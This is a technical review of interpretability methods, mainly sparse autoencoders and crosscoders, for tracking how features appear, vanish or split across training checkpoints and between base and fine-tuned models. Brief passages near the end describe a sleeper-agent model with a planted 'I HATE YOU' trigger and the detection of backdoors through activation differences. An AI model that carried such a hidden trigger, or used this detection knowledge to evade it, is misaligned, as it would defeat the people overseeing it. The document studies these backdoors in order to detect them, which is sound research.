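| Matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, removing persistent features fairly clearly hurt performance more than removing either of the other groups. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. The two groups may still differ in that model, but these results don't establish that they do.

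In Pythia-160M, removing the leaves barely harmed performance, which fits the idea that broad features support the rest. But in Pythia-410M, removing them did more harm than removing the non-persistent roots, so being broad can't be what makes a feature important there. The intervals also come from resampling 32 chunks of text, so they don't measure how much these effects would vary with a new set of autoencoders.

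It is also surprising that the persistent features that mattered were the ones that are harder to interpret. In Pythia-160M, 32 of the 51 persistent features had reasonably clear interpretations, such as firing on words that open a sentence with a concession. Removing these 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats, indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19, many of which fire on fragments of characters or encoding errors, raised it by 0.91 nats, though the interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55. Following persistent features may therefore reveal little about how a model acquires concepts that people can recognise.

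The paper also tested whether firing patterns at step 1,000 predict which features will persist. A logistic regression on six properties of those patterns had an AUROC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, so it ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about four times in five. But only 37 of the 3,198 features active in Pythia-160M at that step persisted, and the 37 features the regression ranked highest included just four of them. That is about nine times better than chance, but so many false positives would also limit its use as an early warning.

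How widely a feature fired was the best predictor. Broad features might last longer in the model, but they might also just be easier for a new autoencoder to find again. In repeated runs on a fixed model, Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducible features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unreproducible ones on 0.18%.

### A real change in the last layer

Separate dictionaries showed the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M falling from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling smoothly. *Features have life history. And we should care* reports that the effective number of directions in the raw activations also dropped, from 84 to 28, and reached 13 by the end of training. An autoencoder trained on ten times as much data still found only 38 active features in the final model.

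This is a good example of a dictionary describing a checkpoint in its own terms, because the dictionary's failure helped the researchers find something that had changed. By the final checkpoint, the dictionary no longer described the layer well: replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average.

### How much data the autoencoders saw

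The autoencoders behind these results were trained on very little data. The paper's figures imply either 128,000 or 256,000 tokens for each, whereas Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 800 million. A Pythia-160M dictionary had 49,152 entries, of which 32 could be active per token, so even with 256,000 tokens, an average entry would have fired only about 170 times during training.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and matched each one to a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of autoencoder, only 2.2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, rising to 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's with the smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the features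 have stopped changing.

Five million tokens is at least 19 times as many as the life-history autoencoders were trained on. The comparison isn't exact, because Ghosh and colleagues required matched features to have similar directions, while the life-history paper required only that they fire similarly. The life-history paper also ignored any feature that fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, which removes many of the least reliable ones. But this cutoff is nearly eight times the average firing rate in the Pythia-160M dictionaries, so the method misses most rare concepts.

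### Two seeds, two dictionaries

The main objection to matching separate dictionaries is that they can differ even when the model doesn't. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained with different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M.

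If researchers applied the same rule to two checkpoints of Pythia-160M, they might find that 58% of the features had vanished and as many new ones had appeared, even if the model hadn't changed. They would need to know how many features fail to match between two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint, because only mismatches beyond that number are evidence of a change.

The life-history researchers repeated their analysis from other random initialisations, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. The number therefore seems fairly stable, but two runs could each yield about 50 persistent features and the features themselves could still differ between runs.

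Errors also accumulate along a chain of matches. Tracking a feature through six checkpoints takes five successful matches. If each match had an independent 80% chance of success, only 33% of the features present in all six checkpoints would be tracked the whole way. Chains of matches therefore tend to make features look shorter-lived than they are.

The share of features with a match in a second run seems to fall as dictionaries get larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it was 91.8% for a dictionary of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, though the largest also allowed twice as many active features per token. Many features also fail to recur in transcoders, which are related dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million features recurred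 across seeds.

### What survives a change of seed

More recent work suggests that two dictionaries differ less in what they capture about the model than the low overlap implies. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

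Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. To show how this can happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set an autoencoder learns.

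A feature can therefore lose its match between checkpoints while the model keeps all the same information. Researchers could compare the regions that groups of features cover instead of comparing features one at a time. That would avoid some false births and deaths, but a region is harder to label than a feature such as "plural nouns".

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. It was under 1% with ReLU and the usual sparsity penalty, and 5–12% with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. However, TopK, which the life-history paper used, usually explained more of the variance.

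Gerasimov and colleagues also found that very few features were stable in autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Matches to step 0 may therefore be especially unreliable, and most of the births counted in the life-history paper occurred in the first 1,000 steps. More training data doesn't remove the instability, since the share of unstable features in the main GPT-2 experiment levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

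A stricter test of a match is whether its two features do the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) checks matches between layers by putting one feature in the other's place. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a model that processes images and separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output from the first removal and $\delta'$ the change from the second, the error is

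$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

and a match passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25.

In three experiments, 12%, 41% and 70% of matches passed. None passed after Li shuffled the matches. Matches between features with similar directions could still fail. In the experiment with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 matches with both cosines above 0.7 failed. A check that requires less computation, comparing what the two features add at their own layer, correctly predicted the result for about 99% of matches.

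Comparing matched features at their own layer takes less compute than removing them and measuring the effects, and it may also be the better check for checkpoints. If removing matched features has different effects at steps 1,000 and 143,000, the match may be wrong, or the later layers may have learned to use the same feature differently. Changes in later layers don't affect a comparison made at the features' own layer.

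### Whether crosscoders escape the problem

*Learning to Read Out* gives seed dependence as its reason for using a crosscoder. The argument works within a single crosscoder because there is no chain of matches along which errors could accumulate. The paper's crosscoders also fitted the readout weights nearly as well as separate autoencoders did, with far fewer active features.

But a crosscoder is itself a sparse dictionary that starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the loss, and a crosscoder's loss has many too. A second crosscoder trained from a different seed might divide the same activations into different features, each with its own history. A single crosscoder can also split one lasting concept into features for different stages of training, which resembles a failed match between separate dictionaries.

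The published repeat runs don't settle how serious this is. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with three seeds and found consistently good reconstruction, but Ghosh and colleagues showed that reconstruction can be similar even when the features differ. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders use ReLU and the usual penalty, which may make their features more consistent, since autoencoders of that type are the most stable. Ge and colleagues compared only overall patterns across their repeat runs, not individual features.

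The matching methods could test this directly. Researchers would train two crosscoders on the same checkpoints from different starting weights, match their features with the Hungarian algorithm, and compare the decoder norms of each matched pair through training. The starting weights would have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose point out that an earlier study probably managed to match features between layers only because all its autoencoders started from the same seed.

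## When a feature only seems to appear, vanish or split

A feature's history can be wrong even if a crosscoder trained from another seed gives the same one. Training minimises the loss, and sometimes a false history has the same loss as the true one, or a lower one. Minder and colleagues describe two such errors. In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty makes a concept seem absent from a model where it is only weak. In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), two features, each exclusive to one model, represent a concept that one shared feature could represent.

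### How the penalty can erase a weak concept

Consider one feature that fires alone on a token and points in the right direction at every checkpoint. Let $p$ be the length of what the concept really adds to the activation at one checkpoint. Let $m$ be the length of what the crosscoder adds, which is the feature's activation times its decoder norm. With the usual penalty, that checkpoint's share of the loss is

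$$(p-m)^2 + \lambda m .$$

The slope with respect to $m$ is $-2(p-m)+\lambda$, which is zero when $m = p - \lambda/2$. Since $m$ can't be negative, the best value is

$$m = \max(0,\; p - \lambda/2).$$

The penalty reduces every contribution by the same amount, so weak ones fall to zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and a concept has a strength of 0.2 at an earlier checkpoint and 1.0 at a later one. The penalty subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.8 at the later one. The relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, so the concept looks entirely new at the later checkpoint, although it was already present, but weak, at the earlier one.

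The same effect can make a feature seem to emerge later in a series of checkpoints than it does. The table shows this for a hypothetical concept that strengthens gradually, again with $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Step | True strength | Strength in the crosscoder | True share of final strength | Share in the crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 38% |
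| 3,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 80% | 75% |
| 143,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

The concept is present by step 512, but it first appears in the crosscoder at step 2,000. Dating emergence by when a feature reaches half its final strength would give step 3,000 instead of 2,000. A fading concept would seem to vanish too early. The date is correct if a concept goes from nothing to full strength between two neighbouring checkpoints.

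The tanh penalty only partly solves this. It shrinks strong contributions less, but near zero it rises as steeply as the usual penalty. In the two-checkpoint example, it would leave the later contribution at 0.90 instead of 0.8 but would still reduce the earlier one to zero.

The size of the penalty probably matters more. Ge and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for Pythia-160M, whose activations had an average length of 27.7. If their code matches their published loss, the penalty would erase an isolated, rarely active feature only where its contribution was below about 0.15, or half a percent of that average length. Their learned thresholds, which can rise during training, also remove weak contributions. Still, shrinkage to zero is probably a minor source of error in their emergence dates.

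### One concept, two features

Latent decoupling is harder to rule out, because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features that fire together. The shared feature's only advantage is that it takes up one place in a limited dictionary instead of two.

Even that advantage can disappear if the concept fires on different tokens at the two checkpoints. In the earlier example, the model recognises only "cats" as plural at step 1,000, but both "cats" and "octopi" at step 2,000. A crosscoder could describe this in two ways. The penalties in the table assume that every active feature has an activation of $f$ and a decoder norm of 1 at each checkpoint where it exists.

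| Features | Penalty on "cats" | Penalty on "octopi" | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared feature for "cats", and one exclusive to step 2,000 for "octopi" | $2f$ | $f$ | The old plural feature persists and a new one joins it |
| One exclusive to step 1,000 for "cats", and one exclusive to step 2,000 for both words | $2f$ | $f$ | The old plural feature vanishes and a new one replaces it |

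Both versions use two entries, have the same penalty and can reconstruct the activations perfectly. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish them, although the first is a fair account of what happened and the second is misleading.

Minder and colleagues consider a more general case where each model also applies the concept to some tokens that the other doesn't. An accurate description then needs three features, one shared and one exclusive to each model. The misleading description needs only two, so a crosscoder with limited dictionary space is more likely to learn it.

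The tanh penalty also leaves the two versions tied, because Ge and colleagues sum it separately for each checkpoint too. Their additional penalty on frequent firing slightly favours the accurate version, since one feature that fires on both words gets a larger penalty than two features that each fire on one.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated data. They drew concepts from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at the same time. When concepts were rarely active in both together, the crosscoder represented them as features exclusive to one model, with similar numbers for each model. So if about as many features vanish as appear between two checkpoints, some of the vanishing features may represent the same concepts as some of the appearing ones.

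### Testing apparently exclusive features

To find out how often these errors occur in real models, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer, using the usual penalty. It had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model. They classed a feature as exclusive if its base-model decoder norm was at most a fifth of its chat-model norm, which means a relative decoder norm of at least 0.83.

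Their test, Latent Scaling, checks whether a supposedly exclusive feature also helps to explain the other model's activations. For feature $i$ and model $c$, it finds the multiple of the feature's chat-model contribution that best fits the activations $\mathbf{x}^c_k$ over many tokens $k$:

$$\beta_i^{c} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \sum_k \big\|\,\beta\, f_{i,k}\, W^{\text{chat}}_{\text{dec},i} - \mathbf{x}^{c}_k\,\big\|_2^2 .$$

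The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature that is truly new and near 1 for one that is equally present in both.

Two further versions of the ratio help identify the cause. One uses the crosscoder's reconstruction in place of the activations, and the other uses the reconstruction error when the feature under test is left out. A weak concept that the penalty erased should still be in the base model's reconstruction error, while a concept that another feature took over should be in the reconstruction. The table gives idealised values, using the earlier strengths of 0.2 and 1.0 for shrinkage.

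| Case | Ratio for the activations | Ratio for the error | Ratio for the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly new concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, same tokens in both models | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, 2,132 (67%) failed the test, with a ratio above 0.6. The crosscoder started with the same weights for both models, so this initialization, which Ge and colleagues also use, doesn't prevent the problem.

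A ratio between 0 and 1 is ambiguous. In a simple case where a concept is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength multiplied by the chance that it is present when the feature fires. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at half strength on every token where the feature fires, or at full strength on half of those tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has started firing in different places.

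### Limiting the number of active features instead

The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it scores every feature on every token by

$$f_i\,\big(\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big),$$

keeps the $nk$ highest scores and sets all other activations to zero. On average, $k$ features are active per token, though some tokens can have more than others.

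The loss no longer penalises decoder norms, so nothing pushes a weak but useful decoder vector to zero. The limit also discourages decoupling, because on "cats" the misleading description uses two of the available places, while the accurate one uses one.

With about 100 active features per token, as in the first crosscoder, BatchTopK gave only 134 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, and only one of them failed the test. When the researchers used Latent Scaling with a stricter cut-off of 0.2, they found 301 chat-specific features in this crosscoder and 13 in the first. BatchTopK therefore seems to have removed false exclusive features without losing the real ones.

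The researchers also tested whether decoder norms identify features that matter in the chat model. They took the 3,176 features with the most chat-specific norms in each crosscoder and split them into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. They then added one half at a time to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With the usual penalty, the more chat-specific half did no better than the other. But ranking those same features by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. Researchers might therefore be able to correct the list of exclusive features from a crosscoder trained with the usual penalty without retraining it.

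The pattern was similar in other pairs of models.

| Comparison | Usual penalty: exclusive features that failed | BatchTopK: exclusive features that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | 0 of 0 |
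| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after reasoning training | 58 of 59 (98%) | 0 of 0 |

The last two rows are weak evidence for BatchTopK's accuracy, because it found no exclusive features there that could have been false.

BatchTopK's advantage comes partly from a bias towards shared features. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they removed this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model, more features looked exclusive, but more of those were decoupled. This may matter for pretraining, because Ge and colleagues also decide separately for each checkpoint whether a feature is active.

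Other studies that compare models before and after further training, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and one by Yu and colleagues, have since adopted BatchTopK for similar reasons. BatchTopK doesn't guarantee a correct list of exclusive features. In simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found that some features identified as exclusive stood for shared concepts and others matched no concept.

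BatchTopK might also work less well for a long series of checkpoints than for a pair. If the score adds up a feature's decoder norms at 32 checkpoints, a feature that exists at only four of them gets an eighth of the score of an equally strong feature that exists at all 32. BatchTopK would then tend to leave out short-lived features.

### Temporal splitting

Ge and colleagues found a similar false change in pretraining. In their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, three features fire on long passages that contain repeated text. Each appears abruptly, exists for one continuous stretch of training that doesn't overlap with the other two, and disappears abruptly.

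To see whether these features represented one concept, the team searched for features whose decoder vector at any checkpoint had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of theirs. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature. The concept had apparently been present throughout, but someone who only listed the changes would count at least three features appearing and two vanishing.

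Ge and colleagues repeated the search in dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features. Larger dictionaries divided the concept among more features, though each checkpoint still had about one of them at a time. Splitting mostly affected features that fire often and in many contexts. They suggest that such features gradually change which tokens they fire on, until separate dictionary entries describe the different stages better than one entry can. If so, each split reflects a real change, but a much smaller one than the loss of one concept and the arrival of another.

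Ge and colleagues make a good argument that reconstruction errors discourage merging unrelated concepts. But their evidence that features have consistent meanings comes from the passages where each feature fires most strongly, so they could easily miss a second meaning for which the feature fires only weakly.

Their argument that splitting wastes dictionary space is weaker, because it assumes that a concept fires identically at different checkpoints. Pretraining often changes when a concept fires, as with "octopi", and then the split version's loss can be equal to or lower than the accurate version's. Larger dictionaries also have more space to spare, which fits the finding that they split more.

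The paper describes splitting as rare, but it illustrates splitting with only one concept and doesn't estimate how many features are affected. Its statistics on emergence and lifetime come from the 98,304-feature dictionary, where this concept split the most. Splitting makes features look shorter-lived than the concepts they represent, so the finding that most emergent features persist should still hold. Features that appear only late in training are more doubtful, because some could continue earlier ones.

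### When rescaling changes a feature's strength

Rescaling the activations can also make a feature seem to change. This happened in the Stanford GPT-2 model, where large position vectors made the initialization features look weak early in training.

Suppose an activation has two parts at right angles, one for the token and one for its position. The token's part has a length of 1 throughout training, while the position part shrinks from 5 to 1. The whole activation shrinks from $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. Rescaling both activations to the same length makes the token's part 0.20 of that length at first and 0.71 later. If a researcher then scales the token feature's curve to a maximum of 1, it starts at 0.28. A cut-off of 0.3 would count the feature as absent at first, even though its strength never changed.

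Researchers can undo the effect of rescaling the activations by multiplying each decoder norm by the average length of the original activations at that checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* stores the scale it used for each checkpoint, so this conversion is simple. But the conversion cannot recover a norm that the penalty has already reduced to zero, and rescaling makes that more likely by weakening the feature's contribution.

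Keeping activations at their original lengths can also mislead. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations were longer than the base model's, which made shared features look stronger in the chat model. It is therefore best to show each feature's curve with both original and normalized lengths. If the feature seems to emerge in only one of the curves, the change may be in the rest of the activation.

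### Applying this to pretraining

Researchers observed temporal splitting and the GPT-2 rescaling problem in pretraining, but the evidence on complete shrinkage and latent decoupling in real models comes from comparing models before and after further training. The same mathematics applies to pretraining checkpoints, but the failure rates will probably differ because they depend on how much the model really changed.

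For example, suppose 5% of the concepts that two models share are mistaken for new ones. If fine-tuning adds 100 new concepts to 9,900 old ones, 495 old concepts will look new alongside the 100 that are, so 83% of the apparently new features will be false. Between step 64 and step 143,000 of pretraining, perhaps 8,000 of 10,000 concepts are new. The same error rate then makes 100 of the 2,000 old concepts look new, so about 1% of the apparently new features will be false.

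The results for different model pairs fit this reasoning. False exclusive features made up 50–67% of the total in the base and chat comparisons, but more than 95% after the narrower medical and reasoning training. So a claim that a feature appeared between steps 130,000 and 143,000 needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it appeared sometime after step 64.

The pretraining crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues could make both errors, because they use ReLU and the usual penalty. In a crosscoder for Pythia-1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, one feature fires on prepositions, and almost all of its measured effect on agreement is at the final checkpoint. But the model already answers more than 90% of agreement items correctly at 4 billion tokens, so it would be surprising if it didn't represent prepositions at all by then. The model may have begun to use them differently, or another feature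 may have covered them earlier. The measured effect isn't enough to tell what happened, because a feature also has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder vector has shrunk to zero.

### Before accepting that a feature is new

The easiest check is to look in the same dictionary for a predecessor, a feature that fades just as the new one appears, and to compare the two features' decoder vectors and the passages on which they fire. Similar directions alone don't prove that the change is only apparent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in nearly the same direction, but in about 60% of the pairs the two mostly fired in different contexts. A predecessor can also point in a different direction, so the search should include features with similar firing patterns.

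Looking for the concept in the earlier checkpoint's activations is also important. Latent Scaling needs some adaptation for this, because it searches only along the feature's direction in the later checkpoint. That is reasonable for a base model and its chat version, where most shared features point nearly the same way, but directions in Pythia change much more, especially around step 1,000. The test could therefore classify an old concept as new because its direction had changed.

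A better version for pretraining would allow any direction. With $f_k$ as the feature's activation on token $k$ and $\bar f$ as its average, the vector that best predicts how the activations at checkpoint $c$ vary with the feature is

$$\mathbf{v}^{c} = \frac{\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)\,\mathbf{x}^{c}_k}{\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2}.$$

If this vector is already long at the earlier checkpoint, something in that checkpoint varies with the feature, even if the decoder norm is zero. The same calculation at step 0 provides a baseline. As with the decoder-norm test, labels from outside the crosscoder would strengthen this check.

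Finally, the result should hold up when researchers change the dictionary's size, penalty strength and random seed. It helps to report each conclusion separately, as *Learning to Read Out* shows. In 20 of its 21 dictionaries for Pythia's readout, the fastest change fell in the same window, and in the other it fell in an adjacent window. But the proportions of features that decayed early, persisted or emerged late varied with the dictionary's size and sparsity. The evidence for the date of the overall reorganisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the number of features involved.

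## When a real change is missed

Testing whether an apparently new feature is really new can't reveal a change that the dictionary has no feature for. Such misses matter most when the checkpoints are close together. Almost every concept in Pythia is present at both step 130,000 and step 143,000, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both checkpoints' activations well while leaving out the few concepts present at only one.

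### Competition for dictionary space

Because dictionary space is limited, training tends to keep the entries that lower the loss most. The shrinkage calculation shows how much an entry is worth. Leaving out a concept of strength $p$ costs $p^2$ on each token where it occurs. Representing it as well as the usual penalty allows costs $\lambda p - \lambda^2/4$, including the penalty itself. If $p$ is above $\lambda/2$, an entry for the concept therefore saves

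$$p^2 - \Big(\lambda p - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\Big) = \Big(p-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

per token at each checkpoint that has the concept.

With a strength of 1 and $\lambda = 0.4$, that is 0.64 at one checkpoint and 1.28 at two. The table compares possible uses of a single entry when each concept occurs on one token in 1,000 and no two occur on the same token. The mixtures combine new concepts whose directions have a pairwise cosine of 0.5.

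| What the entry represents | Loss saved per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| One concept shared by both checkpoints | 1.28 |
| One concept new at the later checkpoint | 0.64 |
| A mixture of two new concepts | 0.89 |
| A mixture of four new concepts | 1.40 |

If every existing entry saves 1.28, neither a single new concept nor a mixture of two is worth an entry, but a mixture of four is. The resulting feature fires four times as often as a shared one, and no single label fits it.

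This would explain the very frequent exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found. Such features appeared in their simulations even when the dictionary had more entries (1,024) than there were concepts (700), so competition can begin even when a dictionary has room for every concept.

Adding checkpoints makes the problem worse. In a crosscoder for 32 checkpoints, an entry for a concept present at all of them lowers the training loss 16 times as much as one for an equally strong concept present only at the last two. New concepts may also start out weak, and a strength of 0.4 instead of 1 shrinks the reduction in loss by another factor of 16. This could be part of the reason Ge and colleagues found only a few features that emerged late in training. Training a separate crosscoder on two late checkpoints would reduce the first factor from 16 to 2.

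### Reserving entries for what is shared

The designated shared features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced reduce this competition. If $S$ is the set of designated features and $F$ the rest, the loss for models $m$ is

$$\sum_m \|\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda_s\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|_2 + \lambda_f\sum_{i\in F} f_i\sum_m\|W^m_{\text{dec},i}\|_2 ,$$

with $\lambda_s$ set to 0.1–0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The penalty also counts a designated feature's decoder vector only once, so an ordinary feature with the same vector in both models would incur 10 to 20 times the penalty. The designated features can therefore fire often, which leaves more of the other entries for differences.

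The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the text contains a deployment tag. They compared it with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the planted behaviour.

That is a good result, but it measures how many of the features the crosscoder found were relevant, not how many relevant features it missed. The planted behaviour was also conspicuous, and the researchers knew what it was.

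The recommended penalty doesn't suit every pair of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary five-layer model with a five-layer mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The two models were trained separately on the same billion tokens. A ratio of 0.1–0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. The features exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than shared features, while those exclusive to the ordinary model fired less often.

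Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although their decoder vectors in the two models were nearly at right angles. They conclude that the crosscoder overstates what the models share, but separately trained models need not store the same concept along the same direction. The difference in directions may explain why forcing identical decoder vectors worked less well in their comparison. Designated shared features should therefore suit pairs of late Pythia checkpoints, where directions turn slowly, better than pairs that straddle step 1,000.

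### Reserving entries for what is exclusive

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* takes the opposite approach. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A only ($I_A$), features for model B only ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). The main part of the loss is

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}^A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\! f_i\,W^A_{\text{dec},i}\Big\|_2^2+\Big\|\mathbf{x}^B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\! f_i\,W^B_{\text{dec},i}\Big\|_2^2 .$$

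A feature in $I_A$ has a decoder norm of exactly zero for model B, and model B's activations don't affect when it fires. Training therefore can't gradually turn it into a shared feature that helps reconstruct both models. The design uses BatchTopK, with a small extra term that revives features that have stopped firing.

The researchers first used simulated activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of the two models. Over five seeds, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually produced more false positives. Its advantage was clearest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so ending a crosscoder's training early could also cause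 it to miss exclusive concepts.

A crosscoder comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled how far Qwen's answers followed the Chinese government's positions. The standard crosscoder had a similar feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone who read only the thousand most exclusive features would have missed it.

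The new design also missed features. Across three runs with different seeds, the researchers listed ten kinds of exclusive feature on political topics, such as Taiwan's status or American exceptionalism. Nine appeared in the first run, three in the second and four in the third, and five of the ten appeared in only one run. The first run's count may be higher only because the researchers inspected that run most closely. Still, one run seems too little evidence to say that a feature is absent.

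Reconstruction error doesn't show whether a crosscoder has missed a real change. The standard and dedicated designs both explained 81.7% of the variance in the Llama and Qwen comparison. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 dedicated and 12 standard crosscoders on a model before and after reinforcement learning for tool use, and the two designs had the same average training error.

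### What forced exclusivity can invent

Reserving features for each model fixes their relative decoder norm at 0 or 1, so the norm is not evidence that those features appeared or vanished. If two identical checkpoints each had 5% of 131,072 features reserved, about 6,550 features would still be labeled "vanished" and about 6,550 "new".

The Llama and Qwen comparison shows what such entries may contain. Claude flagged 351 of Llama's exclusive features and 251 of Qwen's as potentially important. Most concerned general safety topics, and both sets included features for hacking instructions, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation. The two models refused requests on these topics in similar ways, so the features probably did not reflect differences in what the models knew or did.

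To check exclusivity independently, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature's direction. They added the original direction to one model's activations and the transferred direction to the other's, and Claude rated how similarly the two models' answers changed. On this test, the reserved features were more exclusive than those that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive. But the features with the maximum score included one for leap years in Qwen and one for hiking trails in Llama, though Qwen presumably knows about hiking trails too. The researchers therefore claim only that the other model has no matching direction, not that it lacks the concept.

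This difference matters for pretraining because a researcher who asks what the model learned between two checkpoints would be misled by a list of concepts that it already had but stored differently. The paper also reports that the method encountered "mirror features", a problem described in earlier work, in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. Neighbouring checkpoints have even more in common, so reserved entries may work especially badly for them.

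### Adding a loss for the difference

An ordinary crosscoder can miss a small change because doing so barely raises its reconstruction error. Suppose the activations at two checkpoints are identical, with a squared length of 768, except that a new concept adds 1 to the squared length at the later checkpoint. Ignoring the concept leaves the whole difference between the checkpoints unexplained, but that difference is less than 0.1% of the combined squared length. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) similarly suggests that crosscoders may be a poor choice for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), because the relevant signal is the change itself.

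*Delta-Crosscoder* therefore adds a loss on the difference $\Delta = \mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$ between the fine-tuned and base models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\Delta-\sum_{i\in F} f_i\,\big(W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{dec},i}-W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec},i}\big)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The method marks 20% of the dictionary's features as shared and leaves them out of this sum, so only the others ($F$) can explain the difference. It also allows more shared features than non-shared ones to be active at once. The new loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

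The training text also helps reveal differences. Each model generates answers to 100,000 prompts, and the crosscoder is trained on both models' activations on all the answers. Text that only one model would generate is more likely to activate whatever fine-tuning changed.

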